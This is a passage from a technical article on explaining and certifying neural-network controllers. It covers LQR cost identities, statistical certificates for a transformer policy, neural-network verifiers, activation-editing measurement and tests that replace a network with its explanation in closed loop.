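Better recordings also help. Simchowitz and colleagues show that ordinary imitation works if the expert's runs are sufficiently spread out. Zhang and colleagues achieve a useful spread by adding random noise to the expert's actions while recording the actions the expert intended. An imitator's mistakes reach the plant through its actions, so noise in the actions pushes the plant in the same directions as those mistakes would. In the two-mode example, noise of variance 1 on both motors would reduce the faulty account's score from 99% to 66%, while the account with a gain of 0.594 would still score 94%. The cart-pole networks of Smith and colleagues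 had the same problem in practice, failing without perturbed training data.

Better prediction does not guarantee better control either. *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* (2026) studies controllers for a simulated population of neurons whose response to stimulation is scaled by a hidden factor. Training a network longer to predict the next step made it a worse controller. The proposed explanation is that the network's learned sensitivity to stimulation did not properly follow the hidden factor.

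### The exact cost of a wrong action

For a linear plant with quadratic cost, one can calculate exactly how much a wrong rule costs. On the numerical plant, the Riccati equation implies that for any state x and action u,

x² + u² + P(1.2x + u)² − P x² = (1 + P)(u + Kx)².

The left side is the cost of the current step plus the resulting change in the optimal future cost. The right side is zero if u is the LQR action and positive otherwise.

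When these equations are added up over a long run, the future cost that enters at one step cancels against the one subtracted at the next. The disturbance, which has a variance of 1, adds P to the expected future cost at every step. As long as the state's mean square stays bounded, this leaves

average cost = P + (1 + P) × average of (u + Kx)².

Any policy's extra cost is therefore its average squared deviation from the optimal action, multiplied by a fixed weight. With several state variables, the weight is the matrix R + BᵀPB.

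Suppose the gain is 0.594 instead of 0.794. The state then shrinks by a factor of 0.606 per step, and its variance settles at 1.582. The average cost is (1 + 0.594²) × 1.582 = 2.139, compared with 1.952 for LQR. The identity gives the same difference:

2.952 × 0.2² × 1.582 = 0.187.

The average has to be taken along the policy's own trajectory. On recordings of the LQR controller, where the variance of the state is 1.198, the same calculation would give only 0.141. For the account that omits the second mode, the extra cost estimated from the recordings would be about 1%, but the true extra cost is unbounded.

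The identity is a special case of the cost difference lemma, which *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods for the Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2018) traces to earlier work on decision processes. *On the Global Convergence of Imitation Learning* (2019) gives the form used in the check above, for two linear gains. The general lemma compares any two policies with finite costs, so it can also compare an account directly with an imperfect network. The difference may then be negative, because the account may control the plant better than the network does.

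Al-Sunni and colleagues prove the version for noisy measurements and use it to score their LQG policy. The optimal action is then −K x̂, where x̂ is the state estimate from a Kalman filter that receives the policy's own measurements and actions. This score is never negative, whereas the difference in cost between two noisy runs can be negative by chance.

### Certificates for a transformer policy

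In September 2026, Bin Mohaya and colleagues published three guarantees for their LQR policy. The first limits how far the policy's expected training loss on new expert runs can exceed the lowest that the same architecture could achieve. This bound implies nothing about closed-loop behaviour.

The second guarantee assumes that the policy's action error stays below some ceiling c while the recent states are all in a region around zero. If the region is large enough relative to c, a state that starts close enough to zero never leaves the region. On the numerical plant without noise, for example, a state that starts within 1.68c of zero stays there. Bin Mohaya and colleagues do not calculate the corresponding constants for their transformer, so this guarantee remains conditional.

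The third is statistical and produces numerical results. For each of 28 plants, the researchers ran the policy 200 times for up to 500 steps and used the identity to calculate the extra cost as a fraction of the optimal cost. The largest value became the plant's threshold. They then made 1,000 new runs and counted how many exceeded it. If none did, the probability of exceeding the threshold is at most 0.3% with 95% confidence, since at a probability of 0.3%, all 1,000 runs would stay within the threshold only about one time in twenty.

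| Plant | Threshold for extra cost | Median extra cost | Limit on the probability of exceeding the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | 0.0005% | 0.0001% | 2.4% |
| Pendulum | 2.0% | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| Flexible joint robot | 24% | 13% | 0.8% |
| Segway (fine-tuned) | 600% | 13% | 0.5% |
| Inverted pendulum (fine-tuned) | 1,100% | 4.4% | 1.2% |

The limit on the probability was at most 3.1% for every plant, but the thresholds varied widely. Twenty were below 10%, while the certified threshold for the inverted pendulum allows a run's cost to be twelve times the optimum.

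The certificates cover noise-free plants with fully measured states, physical parameters within 10% of their nominal values, and the cost settings used in training. Starting states come from the training distribution, except for the Segway, whose starting states cover only half the usual region. The guarantee ends after 500 steps unless the exact LQR controller takes over. Calculating the score requires the plant's matrices.

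The proofs use very little information about the transformer. The first two guarantees rely only on general properties, such as bounded outputs. The statistical guarantee uses only the policy's actions, so a lookup table that produced the same actions would receive the same certificate.

Other guarantees for learned controllers also tend to come from outside the network. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) reviews the main families of methods. It lists guarantees for imitation learning based on safety margins or on projecting the policy's output onto permitted values, but no built-in guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning.

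### Why a proof is not an explanation

A formal proof of stability can use every weight in a network and still reveal little about how the network works. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) describes software for producing such proofs. The user supplies a Lyapunov function, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else. The software tries to prove that this function decreases at every step from every state in a chosen region.

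To do this, it breaks the network, the plant and the Lyapunov function into elementary operations and bounds each operation above and below with linear functions. It then combines these into a guaranteed bound on the whole expression. If the bound is too loose, the software divides the region into smaller pieces and tries again. The method can handle transformers because they also consist of such operations.

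For the numerical plant without noise, x² can serve as the Lyapunov function. It decreases whenever the effective gain is in the stabilising range, between 0.2 and 2.2. A successful proof would show that the network's effective gain stays in this range throughout the region. The software would return the same result whether the network applied a constant gain of 0.794 or one that varied erratically from state to state within this range.

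An explanation is not a proof, because it usually leaves part of the network's behaviour unaccounted for, but a verifier can bound the part it leaves out. Suppose an explanation describes the action as −0.794x, and the verifier proves that the true action never differs from this by more than 0.5|x|. Each step then multiplies the size of the state by at most 0.406 + 0.5 = 0.906, so the loop is stable.

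### Errors in reading and editing internal states

Testing an account of a network's internals means editing activations, and it helps to know in advance how large an effect each edit should have. Erramilli (2026), in *Mechanistic Tomography*, treats this as a measurement problem. A researcher changes several components at once, records the change in output and repeats this with other combinations:

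r = D e + w

Each row of D describes one edit, e holds the unknown effects of the components, r holds the measured responses, and w is the linear prediction's error. Editing attention heads 2 and 5 together gives only a weighted sum of their effects, but we can separate them by testing enough different combinations.

Erramilli tested this on a small transformer trained on symbols from two independent random processes, each with a hidden state. He divided the network into 32 components, one for each combination of layer and token position. The effects estimated from just 12 combined edits had a correlation of 0.989 with those measured by editing all 32 components separately. The estimates also explained about 94% of the variance in the responses to new combinations. The method worked because four components accounted for nearly all of the effect, and it would have saved few edits if the effects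 had been spread evenly.

The effects of removing components separately do not always add up to the effect of removing them together. Erramilli studied attention heads that help GPT-2 choose the correct name to complete a sentence. Removing the main group of heads lowered the correct name's lead over the wrong one by 0.46, and removing a backup group lowered it by 0.35. Removing both lowered it by 1.87, more than twice the sum of the separate effects. A controller with a spare copy of its state estimate could behave similarly.

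Two further experiments used readings of internal states in a feedback loop that controlled the small transformer itself. A controller read the network's belief about one of the two hidden states, then edited the activations to move that belief towards a target. Erramilli tried ten ways of reading the belief and kept everything else fixed. Less accurate readings generally led to larger control errors, with a rank correlation of 0.95. However, a linear probe sometimes gave slightly better control than the mathematically exact belief, probably because its reading was closer to what the network represented.

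In the second experiment, Erramilli mixed some of the other belief into both the reading and the direction of the edit. The mean squared error of the target belief fell from 25.02 without control to 4.81, close to the 3.56 achieved with the correct reading and direction. But the unrelated belief moved about twice as much, with its movement rising from 0.037 to 0.079. The experiment shows that an edit can reach its target without isolating the intended variable, though it can't show whether the reading or the direction caused the side effect, because both changed together. A researcher who edits a cart-pole network's encoding of the pole's angle should therefore check whether the encoded velocity moves too.

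*ObserverBench* gives a formula for the error that remains when feedback relies on a faulty reading. Suppose repeated edits continue until the reading matches the target. If everything is linear, the true value still misses by

true error = −m − ρ ê,

where ê is the initial error according to the reading, m is how far the true value was above the reading at the start, and ρ is the relative amount by which the true value responds more strongly than the reading. With ê = 1 and m = ρ = 0.2, the true value ends up 0.4 above the target while the reading reports complete success.

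A version of the formula that allows for unfinished convergence predicted the final errors well in small two-block transformers (correlation 0.95 with the actual errors), even though the edits had to pass through a nonlinear block. A probe's readout is therefore not enough to show that an activation edit worked. The researcher needs an independent measure of the result, such as the change in the controller's action.

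### Replacing the network with its explanation

The most direct way to test an explanation is to let it control the plant. The researcher first fixes every number in the explanation and decides how large a discrepancy would count as failure. *History, Adaptation, and Hidden Gain* is a useful example because it froze its protocol before any runs on previously unused plants.

The explanation then replaces the network as the controller in the simulator. It should receive the same inputs as the network and use the same conversion to physical units, which can supply part of the gain. Both sets of runs use the same starting states, disturbances and sensor noise, so any difference between them comes from the controllers.

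The runs have to be long enough to reveal slow instabilities. A mode that grows by 20% per step becomes a hundred times larger in about 25 steps, but one that grows by 1% takes more than 460. Some of the runs should include perturbations that the researcher did not use when developing the account, such as a sudden push to each state variable in turn, noise added to the actions or a small change in the plant. For the two-mode example, the results would be:

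| | Controller | Account without the second mode | Account with gain 0.594 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action variance explained on recorded runs | – | 99% | 94% |
| The same with noise on both motors | – | 66% | 94% |
| Average cost in closed loop | 1.97 | grows without limit | 2.16 |
| Remainder of a push of 1 to the second mode after five steps | 0.01 | 2.49 | 0.08 |

The second account passes the stability test, but its cost is about 10% higher than the controller's, and seven times as much of the push remains after five steps. Whether these differences are acceptable depends on the limits set beforehand.

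A lower control cost than the network's would also count against an explanation. If a network imitates LQR imperfectly, exact LQR will outperform it without explaining its mistakes. The explanation should reproduce the network's control cost and its responses, including the bad ones. It should also predict the network's actions better than a simple regression fitted to the same recorded actions, since otherwise looking inside the network has not improved the prediction.

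When a robot walks, tiny differences can grow until two equally good controllers place its feet in different spots. Comparing the paths step by step would then reject almost any explanation. A fairer test would compare short runs from many matched states, along with longer-term measures such as speed and how often the robot falls.

Replacing the whole network with an explanation cannot distinguish between explanations that produce identical actions, such as a Kalman filter followed by a gain and the equivalent list of weights on past measurements. To tell them apart, the researcher can replace one internal quantity at a time while the rest of the network keeps running. If an explanation is right about how the network computes its state estimate, overwriting the encoded estimate at every step with the value the explanation predicts should leave control unchanged.

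That result could also mean that the network ignores the overwritten activation, so a second run should use a deliberately wrong estimate. If a network applies the LQR gain to an encoded copy of the numerical plant's measured state, raising that copy by 1 at every step should lower each action by 0.794. The plant's average state should then settle at −1.34 instead of zero.
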